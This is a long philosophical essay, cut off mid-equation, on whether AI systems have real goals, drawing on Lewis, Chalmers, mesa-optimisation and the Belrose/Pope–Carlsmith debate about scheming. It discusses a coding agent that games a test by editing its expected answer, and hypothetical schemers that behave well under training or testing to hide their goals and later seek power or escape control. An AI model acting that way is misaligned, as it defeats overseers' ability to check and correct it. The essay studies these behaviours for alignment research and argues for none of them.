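On a crude theory of the coding agent, a request to fix a test tends to cause a desire for the test to pass, and a report that the test has failed tends to cause a belief that it is failing. While the agent is in both states, it tends to try something new. A report that the test has passed removes the belief and ends the attempts. An engineer could look inside the agent for two states related in this way without first deciding what a desire is.

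If an engineer found states in an AI system that occupy the roles that define goals, no further argument would be needed to show that the system has goals. Lewis makes this point about brains. A desire is by definition the state that occupies a certain role, so if physiologists discover that a neural state occupies that role, they can deduce that the neural state is the desire. Lewis compares this to a detective who works out what an unknown "X" did in a murder and then learns that X is Plum. On this view, goals are as real as anything else in the agent, as long as the theory that defines them is true.

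Common-sense psychology might not be true of an AI, or not exactly. Lewis allows for small errors. If the detective is wrong by twenty minutes about when Y went to the attic, the names still refer to the three people who come nearest to fitting the story, provided they come near enough. Common-sense psychology is about people, so a coding agent would presumably fit it imperfectly at best, and Lewis doesn't say how close the fit must be. If the story were equally true of a second trio, Green, White and Scarlet, Lewis would be inclined to call it false and say that X, Y and Z name nobody. By that standard, an agent with two equally good candidates for the state of wanting the test to pass would have no such want. This is surprising, since a second copy of the state wouldn't make the agent any less persistent.

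Functionalists also disagree about which theory should supply the roles. Analytic functionalists, like Lewis, take them from common sense, while psychofunctionalists take them from scientific psychology, whose findings might include details of human memory or learning that no network shares. Chalmers doubts that the ordinary words "belief" and "desire" depend on such details, because they would then exclude Martians who seemed to believe and desire things. If the words are that narrow, researchers can define broader ones.

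### The coding agent, one part at a time

The programmer's request started the agent, so if the agent had a goal, the request prompted it. But the request could equally have triggered a habit or activated a standing desire for high scores.

The second part of the role, combining with beliefs, is harder to check. Changing the expected answer makes sense if the agent wanted the test to pass and believed that its repairs had failed and that it could edit the test file. The role also requires that the same desire would have led to a different action if the agent had believed something else. A single episode can't show this. An experimenter would have to change one belief and keep everything else the same, for instance by falsely telling the agent that the test file is read-only. An agent that wanted the test to pass should then try something else, even though it could still edit the file. In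 the o3 experiment, changing the late version's beliefs about its grader did change its behavior.

The agent was persistent, but some of that persistence came from the harness, which sends the model the whole record, including the request, with each call. So what lasted between attempts may have been a line of text that the network reread at every step. A functionalist can accept a goal stored partly in a text record, but the goal might then belong to the network and harness together, and the network alone might have none. An experimenter could delete the request halfway through and see whether the agent carried on, although the rest of the record would still contain many hints about the request.

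Finally, the agent stopped when it saw the test pass. An agent with a habit triggered only by failure reports would have stopped too. Unless it believed that the old expected answer was a mistake, an agent that wanted correct software should have kept going, because the code still gave the wrong answer. This part of the role therefore counts against the claim that the agent wanted correct software, but does little to help us choose between the other descriptions.

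### Dispositions or inner workings

Each of these checks concerns what the agent would do under certain conditions, and a functionalist who defines goals entirely by the results is close to interpretivism. Suppose two coding agents would behave identically in every possible situation. One has a single state that represents a passing test, and it combines this state with its current beliefs to choose each action. The other has a separate stored rule for every situation. An interpretivist who considers only behaviour must attribute the same goals to both, and so must a functionalist who defines roles only by inputs and outputs.

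*AI Wellbeing* groups Stalnaker's definitions of belief and desire with these views. The definitions can include dispositions to enter further mental states as well as dispositions to act. But Stalnaker identifies those states by how they help explain behaviour, so his definitions still don't require any particular structure inside the agent.

A functionalist can separate the two agents by including some of the processing in the definition of the role. The role might require a single state that helps produce all the relevant actions, or one that can combine with a belief the agent has never had before. The agent with a rule for every situation has no such state. The more a functionalist specifies about the processing, the closer the view comes to representationalism. Anyone who also requires the state to have a content, such as that the test passes, is a representationalist.

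### What gives a state its content

The philosopher Jerry Fodor was a leading representationalist. Goldstein and Levinstein take two requirements from his work. A representation must help cause what the system does, and it must do so in ways that resemble ordinary reasoning. *AI Wellbeing* quotes a 2011 estimate by the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel that probably most philosophers of mind accept some form of representationalism about belief.

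Smallville, a simulated town whose inhabitants are agents built on a language model, provides an unusually clear case of a goal as an internal state. *AI Wellbeing* describes one inhabitant whose written background included the goal of planning a Valentine's Day party. The program gave the language model this goal and a summary of important events, and the model produced plans. The agent then met every resident of the town, invited them, asked what activities they would like and worked their answers into the party. The state that carried the goal's content was an English sentence in a file, which anyone could read, delete or replace. Any goal a network acquires through training is not written out this way, so representationalists need a theory of what makes a pattern of activity about one thing rather than another.

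Some theories appeal to information. Smoke carries information about fire, and on Fred Dretske's definition a state carries the information that *p* if, given suitable background conditions,

P(*p* | the state occurs) = 1.

Others ask only that the state make *p* more probable. AI researchers look for such information with probes, small classifiers trained on a network's activations. But information alone can't explain how a state could misrepresent something. In Millière and Buckner's example, flies usually cause a certain neural state in a frog, but bees sometimes cause it too. If the state represents whatever causes it, it represents flies-or-bees, and a frog that snaps at a bee has made no mistake.

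Goals pose a further difficulty for these theories. An agent's desire for a test to pass is usually active while the test is failing, so if a state represented the circumstances in which it usually occurs, this desire would represent the test failing.

Theories of causal use do better here because they define what a state represents by its effects. On these theories, a state represents something if it drives processing and behaviour directed at that thing. Chalmers classes Stalnaker's definition of desire as a principle of this type. Researchers test for use by changing the state. A language model that has read "I ate these" should assign a higher probability to "apples" than to "apple" as the next word. If researchers find the activity that seems to encode the plural, change it to the singular and see "apple" become more likely, the model was probably using that activity to track grammatical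 number. Chalmers says the weakness of these theories is that a state's use often fits several possible contents. For example, rewriting the expected answer fits both the goal of getting a pass and the goal of getting a high score.

Structural theorists think a representation works like a map, on which the distances between marks mirror the distances between places. But the same structure can match many different things, so Millière and Buckner also require that the system's success at its task depend on the match.

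According to teleological theories, what a state represents depends on its history. It represents what evolution, or some similar process, selected it to respond to. If evolution favoured a frog's neural state because it helped frogs catch flies, then responding to a bee is an error. In a neural network, the selecting process is training. But history does not always settle what a state represents. Goldstein and Levinstein describe toads whose perceptual states respond to small, dark, moving objects. On the teleological theory they report, the states represent those objects. But the states were useful because such objects were often flies, so someone could argue that they represent flies. Similarly, if training strengthened a state because it led to passing tests, and passing tests always led to high scores, the state might represent either passing tests or getting high scores.

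Chalmers reports that philosophers increasingly combine information with use, since neither seems able to do the whole job.

### Goldstein and Levinstein's five conditions

Goldstein and Levinstein draw five conditions from these theories, without choosing between them, and argue that language models meet all five. A model must have internal states that carry information about the world, help cause its outputs and take part in recognisable reasoning. The structure of these states must mirror what they represent, and a process of selection must have produced them.

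For the first two conditions, they rely heavily on Othello-GPT, a model trained on lists of moves in a board game. Probes recovered the state of the board from the model, and edits to that state changed its moves. For the condition about reasoning, they cite an experiment with GPT-4 on stories about improvised objects, such as a bundle of thick cloth that someone ties to a four-foot stick to wipe up a spill. According to the psychological theory behind the experiment, when people decide whether to call such an object a mop, its physical structure and what the user does with it should matter more than why someone made it. GPT-4's judgments showed the same pattern. The structural evidence includes a test in which GPT-3, an earlier text-only model, had to say where a 1 lay in a grid of 0s. After seeing examples of only northerly or easterly directions, it could also label southerly and westerly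 ones.

The mop and grid experiments are weaker support than the probes because researchers had to infer what is inside the model from its answers. Those who ran the mop experiment declined to conclude that GPT-4 builds causal models of objects.

Goldstein and Levinstein compare selection by training with selection by evolution. Evolution works on random mutations, whereas training adjusts weights in whichever direction reduces error. They consider this difference irrelevant, since both processes give a state something it is supposed to do. Millière and Buckner report the argument that post-training can select for states that keep track of the world, because it rewards factual accuracy. This is a reply to the objection that predicting the next token selects only for states that keep track of words. The reply is even more convincing for a coding agent, whose reward depends on whether its code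 runs.

Another objection is that a model trained on text has never had any contact with cats, and so can't represent them. Goldstein and Levinstein point out that cats caused people to write about cats, and that representation doesn't always need a direct causal link anyway. A barometer reading represents a coming storm, though neither causes the other and a drop in air pressure causes both. The objection has little force against the claim that a coding agent wants a test to pass, because the agent runs the test and reads the result, and so has about as much contact with the test as a programmer does.

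They concede that a system can meet their conditions to varying degrees, and that even a robot vacuum may meet some of them slightly. They also cite evidence that Othello-GPT chooses its moves with thousands of narrow rules. They still see a strong case that language models represent the world.

Goldstein and Levinstein are much less sure that models have beliefs and desires, which would also require stable dispositions to act. Some of their evidence comes from the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to divide a sum of money and the other accepts the division or leaves both with nothing. A version of ChatGPT based on GPT-3 tended to offer more if it had already played the responder. The GPT-4 version didn't change its offers, but as responder it asked for less if it had already been the proposer. Goldstein and Levinstein find these adjustments suggestive, along with the long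 plans that coding agents make. But models' sensitivity to prompts is again a problem, because they doubt that a representation which guides behaviour so unsteadily can count as a belief. They leave the question open, but they think it will be easier for a representationalist to settle than for an interpretivist, because researchers have complete access to a model's internals and much less behavioural evidence about models than about people.

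### Representing an outcome without wanting it

Even a complete theory of content doesn't settle whether a system wants what it represents. An AI system that represents the members of some group as often being denied loans may simply be well informed, as Chalmers notes, or it may have those denials as a goal.

Beliefs, suppositions and desires with the same content differ in their causal roles, so a representationalist still needs functionalism's account of those roles to tell them apart. The coding agent's belief that the test passes should disappear when the agent reads a failure report, but its desire that the test pass should persist and lead it to work toward that result. If researchers artificially strengthened the belief, the agent would have less reason to continue, whereas strengthening the desire should make it try harder. A supposition that the test passes should affect the agent's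 inferences only temporarily.

An agent can also represent someone else's goal. The coding agent had the programmer's request in its record, so it very likely represented that the programmer wanted the test to pass. That would be a belief about the programmer. An agent that cared only about its score could have the same belief and use it to work out how to score well.

The philosopher Patrick Butlin sets a higher standard for desire than for agency. As Millière and Buckner explain his view, a system is an agent if it can learn to select actions that help it reach a goal over several steps. To have desires, it must also use its goals in practical reasoning and have acquired a coherent set of them through learning. Most agents built on language models get their goals from their designers, so they don't meet the standard for desire. A tendency to seek high scores, learned through reinforcement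 learning, might therefore be closer to a desire than a goal the designer specified would be.

### Thought logging

Chalmers uses the term "propositional interpretability" for the project of finding out what attitudes an AI system has, and to which propositions. It is part of mechanistic interpretability, which explains what AI systems do by studying their internal mechanisms. Lewis never meant interpreting Karl to be a practical task, but Chalmers thinks interpreting AI systems comes close to being one.

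Chalmers proposes building a "thought logging" system that would take a network's computations as input and produce a running list of its attitudes. The logging system might also need facts about the network's surroundings, because on many theories these help determine what a state is about. His sample log for a chess program starts with the goal of winning the game, followed by a judgment, with a confidence of 0.8, that moving the queen to f8 will win. The program then forms the goal of making that move and makes it. A complete log could be infinitely long, because anyone who believes one thing arguably also believes endless trivial consequences of it, so Chalmers suggests recording only the attitudes that are active or important. Ideally, the log would also include the network's reasons for each attitude and the mechanism behind it.

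Such a log would distinguish the three descriptions of the coding agent, even though the agent acted the same way in each case.

| Entry | It wants the test to pass | It wants a high score | It has a habit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goal | The test passes | My score is high | None |
| Judgment | If I change the expected answer, the test will pass | If I change the expected answer, the test will pass and my score will be high | The test has failed again |
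| New goal | I change the expected answer | I change the expected answer | None |
| Action | Edits the expected answer | Edits the expected answer | Edits the expected answer |

Nobody can produce such a log yet. Chalmers reviewed the main methods in 2025 and found that they revealed something about what models take to be true but very little about what goals models have.

In causal tracing, researchers disrupt a model's activity until it no longer completes "The Eiffel Tower is in" with "Paris", then restore parts of the original activity to see which bring the answer back. They can then adjust the part that matters most so that the model places the tower in Rome and even recommends flying there. The method locates one apparent belief at a time, and Chalmers notes that it doesn't apply to goals as it stands. Probes are limited because training them requires examples for which researchers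 already know the answer. Researchers know which squares of a board hold a black piece, but they have no independent list of a network's goals.

A sparse auto-encoder is a second network that represents a model's activity as a small number of active "features" out of millions. Many features seem to correspond to concepts, such as the Golden Gate Bridge, and few to propositions or attitudes. One feature is active when the model is being sycophantic, which looks more relevant to alignment. But this feature may mark a trait rather than a goal, because, as Chalmers points out, a person can be sycophantic without having the concept of sycophancy.

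A model's written reasoning already comes in sentences, and some of them mention goals. But it is often inaccurate about why the model gave its answer and is likely to leave out attitudes that mattered. Newer tools may do better, such as the "activation oracles" that Goldstein and Levinstein mention. These are language models that take another model's activations as input and answer questions about them in ordinary language. Researchers have used them to uncover misalignment that further training introduced, but would still have to check an oracle's answers about goals against other evidence.

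Chalmers thinks a thought log would be useful even if a network's algorithm determines everything it does. He accepts that explaining the network by its algorithm will often give better predictions. But people may be unable to follow such an explanation, it doesn't give the system's reasons, and it can miss generalisations, much as Dennett's Martians did. Chalmers also requires less internal structure than Fodor does. He thinks a system can have propositional attitudes even if its architecture isn't built around them, so an entry in the log could be true without a separate component corresponding to it.

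### Objectives that a network searches with

Alignment researchers have their own, stricter version of the idea that a goal is an inner state. *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) defines an optimiser as a system that searches internally through possible outputs, plans or policies for those that score well on an objective it explicitly represents. Producing a good result isn't enough. A bottle cap keeps water in a bottle, but it isn't an optimiser, because its designer did all the searching.

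Training also searches through possible settings of a network's weights for those that do well on what Hubinger and colleagues call the base objective. In reinforcement learning, this is usually the expected reward. Sometimes the network that training finds is itself an optimiser. They call such a network a mesa-optimiser, from a Greek word for "below", and the criterion it uses in its own search its mesa-objective. Programmers choose the base objective but not the mesa-objective, which is whatever criterion happened to produce good performance in training.

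Hubinger and colleagues contrast the mesa-objective with the behavioural objective, which an ideal observer would infer from the system's behaviour. Every object has a behavioural objective. A brick's might score whatever the brick does as 1 and everything else as 0. Dennett would find no pattern there, because stating that objective takes as long as listing the behaviour, and Hubinger and colleagues also consider it useless. Interpretivists identify a system's goals with something like a behavioural objective that is worth knowing, whereas the mesa-objective depends entirely on the network's internal workings.

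The paper's example is an agent that learns to find its way through mazes in which every door happens to be red. Its reward in training follows O_base, but O_alt would have given exactly the same rewards:

O_base = 1 if the agent reaches a door, otherwise 0

O_alt = 1 if the agent reaches something red, otherwise 0

In a new maze with blue doors and red objects that aren't doors, an agent with O_alt as its mesa-objective would skilfully navigate to a red object instead of a door.

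To meet this demanding definition, the coding agent would have to consider several possible edits, predict what each would do and choose between them by a standard it represents, such as whether the test passes. An agent's written reasoning sometimes looks like this, although the choice may depend on something the reasoning leaves out. An agent that pursued passing tests just as relentlessly through learned shortcuts would have no mesa-objective, even if it fitted the functionalist's role quite well. Hubinger and colleagues say in a footnote that they assume search is enough to produce coherent objectives, but that it is unclear whether search is necessary or sufficient. Critics such as Belrose and Pope doubt that networks have a "goal slot" that could hold such an objective.

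Hubinger explained the choice of definition to Daniel Filan on the podcast AXRP (2021). He saw nothing necessarily wrong with behavioural definitions such as the intentional stance, but thought they made it hard to estimate how likely training is to produce an optimiser. Filan objected that training mostly selects for behaviour, so behaviour ought to be easier to predict. Hubinger agreed that it selects for behaviour, but replied that many different networks behave identically on the training examples. Which of them emerges depends on the training's inductive biases, its tendency to favour some networks, such as simpler ones, over others that perform equally well. Working out which networks those biases favour requires some idea of their internal structure.

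### What an inner state could explain

The red-door example also provides the best argument for realism about goals. Before anyone tests the agent on blue doors, its record fits both objectives perfectly. But if researchers found a state in the network that stands for red things, and a process that plans routes to whatever that state stands for, they could predict where the agent would go in a maze with blue doors and explain why. Hubinger and colleagues expect a mesa-optimiser to keep pursuing its mesa-objective in unfamiliar conditions because it computes its behaviour from that objective. A summary of the agent's behaviour in old mazes gives no reason to expect the same behaviour in a new one unless something inside the agent carries over.

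An interpretivist can reply that the relevant behaviour always included what the agent would do in other circumstances. An agent that would go to red objects already differs from one that would go to blue doors, even if nobody has tested either. This reply is fair, and it means the two sides may agree about what the agent wants. But the interpretivist has not yet explained why the agent would go to red objects, and without looking inside the agent, must run the test to find out whether it would.

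Sometimes running the test is dangerous or impossible. In the AXRP interview, Hubinger describes a model that wants to reach a green arrow, while its training rewards it for reaching the end of the maze. If the model realises this, it may go to the end of every training maze so that training doesn't change what it wants, and head for the arrow only after its developers deploy it. Until then, it behaves exactly like a model that wants to reach the end. A realist can say how the two models differ even while they behave the same, and where to look for the difference.

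Researchers can also intervene on an inner state. If they changed the maze agent's state to stand for blue things, and the agent then planned sensible routes to blue objects in mazes it had never seen, the state would be doing what a realist thinks a goal does. If the coding agent wants to pass tests, suppressing that want should stop several tricks at once, including editing the expected answer, writing code that recognises the test and redefining equality. If each trick came from a separate habit, researchers would have to fix each one separately.

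Chalmers recounts that when researchers amplified the Golden Gate Bridge feature in one of Anthropic's models, the model talked about the bridge obsessively. That hardly shows that it wanted anything to do with the bridge. If an intervention changes an agent's goal, the agent should choose different actions to achieve the new goal, and those choices should still depend on its beliefs.

Realists also take a risk that interpretivists avoid, because evidence about a system's internals could show that it lacks the goals they attributed to it. If researchers looked inside the coding agent and found only thousands of narrow rules, a representationalist would have to conclude that it had never wanted the test to pass, no matter how well attributing that goal to it had predicted its behavior.

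## Goal reductionism: behaviour first, goals second

Belrose and Pope expect an AI system to contain something like a collection of narrow rules. They set out this view in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom* (February 2024), an essay attacking a well-known reason to fear schemers, which are AIs that behave well in training so that they can gain power later. They put the chance that scheming will emerge spontaneously at perhaps 0.1% or less. Much of the debate that followed was about probability, but the essay also gives four arguments that an AI's goals summarise its behaviour rather than explain it.

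### Counting possible goals

The essay responds to a report by the AI safety researcher Joe Carlsmith. *Scheming AIs* (Carlsmith 2023) describes the "counting argument", which starts from the claim that an AI that earns high reward without scheming needs a fairly specific goal. If training rewards it for collecting gold coins, its goal must be gold coins, something that nearly always goes with them, or the reward itself. A schemer could have almost any goal, such as making as many paperclips or staples as possible over all time, because earning reward now may help it survive to pursue that goal later. More of the possible goals are therefore schemers' goals, so, other things equal, we should expect training to produce a schemer. Carlsmith gives more weight to a "hazy" version, which relies only on the idea that there seem to be lots of ways to end up with a schemer. On this version, the possibility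 deserves substantial weight unless someone can explain why training would avoid it.

Belrose and Pope reply that the same reasoning would show that neural networks can't learn general rules. There are vastly more ways to memorise the training examples than to learn the rule, because a network that memorises can give any answers to new questions, while one that has learned the rule must give the right ones. In one experiment they cite, researchers trained a network on 992 four-digit addition problems. About 10 to the power of 430 million functions get all 992 right, and the network learned to add even though hardly any of those functions give correct answers to other addition problems.

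They blame the principle of indifference, which assigns equal probability to every outcome when there is no reason to favour one. Its results depend on how the outcomes are listed. *Counting arguments in AI safety* (2026) illustrates this with Bertrand's paradox, which concerns the probability that a random line across a circle is longer than the side of the largest equilateral triangle that fits inside. The probability is 1/3 if the line's two ends are random, 1/2 if its distance from the centre is random, and 1/4 if its midpoint is a random point in the circle. Anyone who counts possible AI goals has to make a similar choice about how to list them.

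The essay discusses goals because of one attempt to rescue the principle of indifference. The philosopher Michael Huemer suggests applying the principle only to whatever explains the other facts. If an AI's goals explain its behaviour, we could count goals but not behaviours. This would preserve the argument about schemers while still ruling out the one about memorising. Belrose later described the essay's attack on this idea of goals as a fallback argument for readers who still accept some form of indifference.

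Evan Hubinger, who led the paper on learned optimisation, objected that the essay should count settings of a network's weights, or programs, instead of the functions they compute. Suppose the weights hold 1,000 bits. If a rule for addition takes up 100 of them, the other 900 can be anything, so 2⁹⁰⁰ settings implement the rule. If a table of memorised answers takes up 600 bits, only 2⁴⁰⁰ settings are left, even if each gives different answers to new problems. This count correctly predicts that networks learn rules. It might still favour schemers if a schemer takes few bits to specify.

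Carlsmith replies to the essay by asking what else someone who knows little should believe. If Bob ate out in a town with a thousand Chinese restaurants, a hundred Mexican ones and one Indian one, it seems reasonable to suspect that he ate Chinese food. Learning that he once played golf in a town with many more cinemas than golf courses shouldn't change that suspicion much. The strict counting argument fails, but Bob's case suggests that the hazy one still gives some reason for uncertainty. Carlsmith sees little reason to accept Huemer's rule, so he can worry about schemers even if goals aren't explanatorily basic.

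### What reductionism says, and whether Dennett agrees

Belrose and Pope illustrate goal realism, the view that goals are more basic than behaviour, with a picture from Carlsmith's report. In this picture, an AI has a "goal slot" and a separate "goal-achieving engine", and changing only what is in the slot makes the engine pursue something else. Carlsmith attributes the picture to some analyses of scheming and doubts that it fits humans.

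According to goal reductionism, an AI just learns many heuristics, or rules of thumb, that each apply in certain contexts. People may find it convenient to say that the AI has a goal, and a self-aware AI might say so too, but the behaviour comes first and no true goal underlies it.

Someone could also reduce goals to states inside the system, as Lewis did. Belrose and Pope acknowledge this in a footnote, but reply that an agent's goal can't change unless its behaviour changes in some possible scenario. They take this as a sign that behaviour is more basic. That doesn't follow. The pins in a lock can't change height without changing which keys would open it, but the pin heights explain why a key works, not the other way round.

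Belrose and Pope list Dennett, Paul and Patricia Churchland, and Alex Rosenberg as philosophers who hold some form of reductionism. Yet their essay says that Rosenberg and the Churchlands deny that mental states can truly be about anything. In a comment on the essay, David Mathers objected that this denial, taken literally, would mean nobody has ever thought about going to the shops for milk. He contrasted it with the view that mental states are real but consist of dispositions to behave, which is much closer to Dennett's.

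Dennett would agree with much of reductionism. He thought that when two attributions predict equally well, no deeper fact settles which is right, and a heap of heuristics could produce the patterns he had in mind. But he also thought the patterns were real, and that people who recognise them can predict what will happen in situations they have never seen, as the Earthling does with Mrs Gardner's guests. That prediction could have been wrong, whereas a way of sorting past behaviour into categories doesn't have to predict anything new.

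On Dennett's account, an AI would be a schemer, whatever its internal mechanism, if it behaved well whenever people could correct it and worked towards the same outcome in many different ways whenever they couldn't. According to Carlsmith, most discussion of alignment assumes only that attributing goals to some advanced AIs will predict their behaviour well, and leaves the mechanism open. Reductionism about goals therefore gives no reason by itself to think scheming less likely. The empirical claim about heuristics might give one, because rules tied to particular contexts might never produce a long-term plan.

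On the Effective Altruism Forum, Matthew Barnett shared much of the essay's scepticism about counting arguments, but he expected people to deliberately design AIs with goals and thought a reductionist could still say that AIs want things. Belrose replied that she and Pope hadn't meant to deny that some AIs would be well described as having goals. That concession brings them closer to Dennett and makes it less clear what they think realists get wrong in practice.

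### The cost of a goal slot

Belrose and Pope doubt that training would produce a goal slot, because a slot is inefficient. They quote Beren Millidge, who points out that a system able to pursue any goal must store information that is useless for its current goal and pass up shortcuts that work only for that goal. They add that engineers generally get better results by training a whole network for a task than by assembling it from separately trained modules.

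A network can develop separate parts even if nobody assembles it from them. Animals have hearts and livers, although neither organ was tested on its own before becoming part of an animal. The stronger reply is that the benefits of a separate slot for goals may outweigh its drawbacks. John Wentworth had argued for this two years earlier in *What's General-Purpose Search, And Why Might We Expect To See It* (johnswentworth, 2022). He defines general-purpose search as a process that can take any of a wide range of goals and return a plan for achieving it.

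Someone planning a drive from Los Angeles to Seattle might begin by looking for a route to Sacramento. That is the same kind of problem with a different destination, so a planner that accepts new destinations can call itself to solve parts of the original problem. Wentworth also thinks that useful heuristics depend more on the environment than on the goal. For example, a busy person should start by finding a gap in the calendar, whether they are planning a holiday or a trip to buy food. One reusable process can take fewer parameters than many specialised ones. Wentworth argues that training tends to find solutions that use few parameters because the remaining parameters can vary freely, so more networks implement those solutions.

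This is a good answer to Millidge's point about waste, because an agent with a single goal still has to pursue many subgoals. Ivan Vendrov, in a comment on Wentworth's post, found much of the case persuasive but thought the argument from subproblems applied only to recurrent networks, which feed their results back into themselves, and not to the transformers that language models are based on. This limit only partly applies to a coding agent, because it can write down a subgoal and read it at the next step.

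However, a slot that accepts goals need not contain a lasting one. When a programmer asks a coding agent to make a test pass, the request might fill the slot until the next programmer's request replaces it. The counting argument is about goals that training leaves in the network and that persist across tasks. Wentworth's argument makes the slot more plausible, but it doesn't show what, if anything, stays there between tasks.

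Carlsmith separates "clean" goal-directedness, which has a slot for the goal and an engine that pursues it, from "messy" goal-directedness, in which a tangle of heuristics, impulses and desires produces behaviour that looks directed at a goal. He thinks messiness is quite likely in AIs and suspects humans are somewhere in between. People can often do an unfamiliar task decently at the first attempt, so they must have some ability to reason towards new goals, but much of human thinking is less tidy. Some critics of Belrose and Pope's essay likewise think its view of goals is mostly right about language models but wrong about people.

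Training changes a network in tiny steps, each of which has to improve its reward, and messiness would make it harder for these steps to produce a schemer. If an AI has a clean goal slot that holds short-term curiosity, training might only have to remove the time limit to give it a long-term goal worth scheming for. In a messy AI, training would have to redirect many impulses and might also have to build the reasoning that connects the new goal to earning reward. Carlsmith allows that a messy AI could become a schemer another way, by reflecting on its conflicting impulses and deciding that it "really wants" something long-term. He doesn't think human experience gives much reason to expect this, since many people never reflect this way and many who do still choose short-term goals.

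### The hospital planner

Belrose and Pope think we might learn little about what a system does from its objective, even if its network contained an explicit one and searched for plans that scored well on it. They imagine a planner for hospital operations. A language model writes N possible plans, and a classifier trained on past cases estimates how likely each plan is to lead to a malpractice lawsuit. The system picks the plan with the lowest estimate. They argue that "it wants to minimise the chance of a lawsuit" could be a poor description of this system, because its choices also depend on which plans the language model tends to write.

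A simple bound shows how much they depend on it. If the language model writes a particular plan with probability *p*, the system chooses that plan with probability at most

N × *p*

because the plan must first appear among the N candidates. With 1,000 candidates, a plan that the model writes once in a billion attempts has at most a one-in-a-million chance of being the choice, however well it would prevent lawsuits.

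A much larger N would let the system find strange plans that exploit the classifier's mistakes, perhaps one that tells staff to clean the operating room constantly and never operate. Belrose and Pope don't expect the system to settle on blackmailing the hospital into cancelling surgery, or on hacking the server that calculates the scores. The classifier learned from old records which features separated safe plans from risky ones, so a plan can score higher by mentioning more cleaning and more checks. They conclude that calling something inside a system an "objective" tempts people to imagine that the whole system wants it.

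The example warns against trusting the label on an inner objective. But the system was searching for low scores from this classifier, not for plans that prevent lawsuits, and endless cleaning is a very effective way to get a low score. Belrose and Pope could predict the cleaning only because they knew how the system worked inside. Someone who had seen only its ordinary choices would have expected it to keep recommending sensible operations. The example therefore supports the realist view that internals can help predict what a system will do under new conditions.

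The planner also lacks the model of the world that Carlsmith assumes the AIs in his report will use to make plans. The classifier rates a plan by its features and doesn't work out what would happen if the staff followed it. Belrose and Pope expect real inner optimisers to be more elaborate but to behave similarly, because any such search must use scores from some internal classifier. That may be true, but an AI that predicted the consequences of its plans and scored those consequences could discover that an unfamiliar plan would work. The planner can't do this, so its failure to scheme is weak evidence about whether an AI that can would scheme.

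People sometimes act on goals they represent explicitly. Carlsmith's reply gives the example of buying a flight to New York because he wants to go there. He represents both that goal and how the flight will achieve it. A reductionist description of the purchase as part of a pattern of New York-seeking behaviour leaves out how he came to choose a flight. Carlsmith thinks AI models will be goal-directed in a fairly substantial sense if they reason about explicit goals as strategically as people do. He agrees that scheming becomes a much stranger hypothesis if they are goal-directed only in some thinner sense.

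### Fodor's frog

Fodor raised a puzzle about frogs much like the earlier one about toads. Where small black dots are quite often flies, a frog that aims at black dots will catch as many flies as one that aims at flies, so natural selection can't favour one over the other. Fodor insisted that there is still a fact about which one the frog aims at. Since selection couldn't account for this fact, he concluded that something was wrong with the theory of natural selection.

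Belrose and Pope find this conclusion absurd and blame Fodor's goal realism for it. They think pessimists about AI make the same mistake when they worry that training will produce an AI that aims at some proxy for what its developers wanted. Following Rosenberg, they deny that the frog has an inner goal with precise content. Real-world representations are always fuzzy, they say, because people abstract them from regularities in behaviour.

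Mathers replied that the essay had conflated two views. Someone can believe that a goal is a real state inside an animal or a network without believing that its content is perfectly precise. A combination of firing neurons might really be the representation that makes the frog snap, even if nothing settles whether it represents flies or black dots. So Fodor could be wrong to demand precise content, and the inner state would still explain the snapping. Mathers's reply succeeds, but it does not affect goal realism as Belrose and Pope define it.

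The frog's goal may also be less uncertain than its ordinary diet suggests. If a researcher rolled a black pellet past the frog and it snapped, "black dots" would predict its behaviour better than "flies" would. Belrose and Pope can accept this result, since they hold that two goals differ only if behaviour would differ in some possible scenario.

### Behaviour in the situations an AI is likely to meet

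Belrose and Pope consider a narrower range of scenarios when they turn to alignment. They say that evolution and training only have to produce systems that behave the right way "in all scenarios they are likely to encounter", and that such systems will be aimed at the right things in every sense that matters in practice. By this standard, it doesn't matter whether a frog would snap at a black pellet if it is unlikely to encounter one.

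Human evolution is an awkward example for goal reductionists, because people's circumstances changed. *Ability to solve long-horizon tasks correlates with wanting things* describes aliens watching early humans, who wanted good meals, warm nights and friends who admired them. These wants led people to pass on their genes very successfully in those conditions, so the aliens might have said that humans were acting as though they wanted to maximise their genetic fitness. But humans later invented birth control, which created situations where their behaviour no longer fitted that description.

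An AI's developers face the same difficulty, which the word "likely" can obscure. A situation that comes up once in a million sessions is unlikely in any particular session, but an agent that runs ten million sessions a day will meet it about ten times daily. Some situations are also hard to rehearse. Carlsmith suggests that early in training, developers could test an AI for long-term goals by offering it more gold coins later if it takes fewer now, and train it not to accept. But a schemer that understands it is in training might refuse the offer in order to hide its goal. Its behaviour in the test would then be a poor guide to what it would do if it had a real chance to escape human control.

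The best evidence for Belrose and Pope's optimism is that networks usually generalise well. Tom Goldstein and colleagues deliberately trained networks that were nearly perfect on the training examples but scored below 53% on new ones, where guessing would score 50%. Many had weights close to those of a normally trained network, which scored 98.5%. Ordinary training therefore avoided bad solutions that were nearby. Belrose and Pope also cite John Miller and colleagues, who found that performance in training predicts performance on tests that look fairly different. These results make ordinary failures less worrying, but they don't concern systems that could gain something by behaving differently after training.

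Belrose and Pope also argue, for such systems, that networks are biased towards functions whose outputs change little when the inputs change, whereas a schemer must change its behaviour dramatically when it notices a subtle sign that it could succeed. Carlsmith questions in reply whether a schemer's behaviour really differs between training and testing, since it pursues the same goal in both. The answer depends on whether we compare its actions, which change suddenly, or its goals, which don't. Settling this requires evidence about which kind of similarity training favours, and neither definition of a goal provides that evidence.

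### Predicting goals from training data

Belrose and Pope argue that reductionism makes an AI's goals easier to predict. They say that gradient descent, the usual method of adjusting a network's weights, shapes virtually all AIs to imitate some distribution of data. If the data contain behaviour that people would describe as pursuing a goal, an AI that models the data well will behave in ways that deserve a similar description. Researchers can therefore study the data to predict the AI's goals, whereas realism, in Belrose and Pope's view, leads only to unfalsifiable speculation about an "inner actress" with alien motives. They admit that their approach doesn't yet show which of several conflicting patterns an AI will follow in unfamiliar situations, or how those patterns affect an agent over a long period.

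The charge that a realist's claims about a network's goals are unfalsifiable is too strong, because studies of the network's internals could provide evidence against them. The advice to look at the data is sound, especially for a model that has learned mainly by predicting text. It is harder to apply to reinforcement learning, which became much more important to coding agents after the essay appeared.

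Belrose and Pope count reinforcement learning as a generalised form of imitation, and the equations partly support them. In ordinary imitation, the algorithm adjusts the weights to increase

Σ log π(action | situation)

where π is the probability that the model gives to each action someone has demonstrated. REINFORCE, a basic reinforcement-learning algorithm, instead increases

Σ (*R* − *b*) log π(action | situation)

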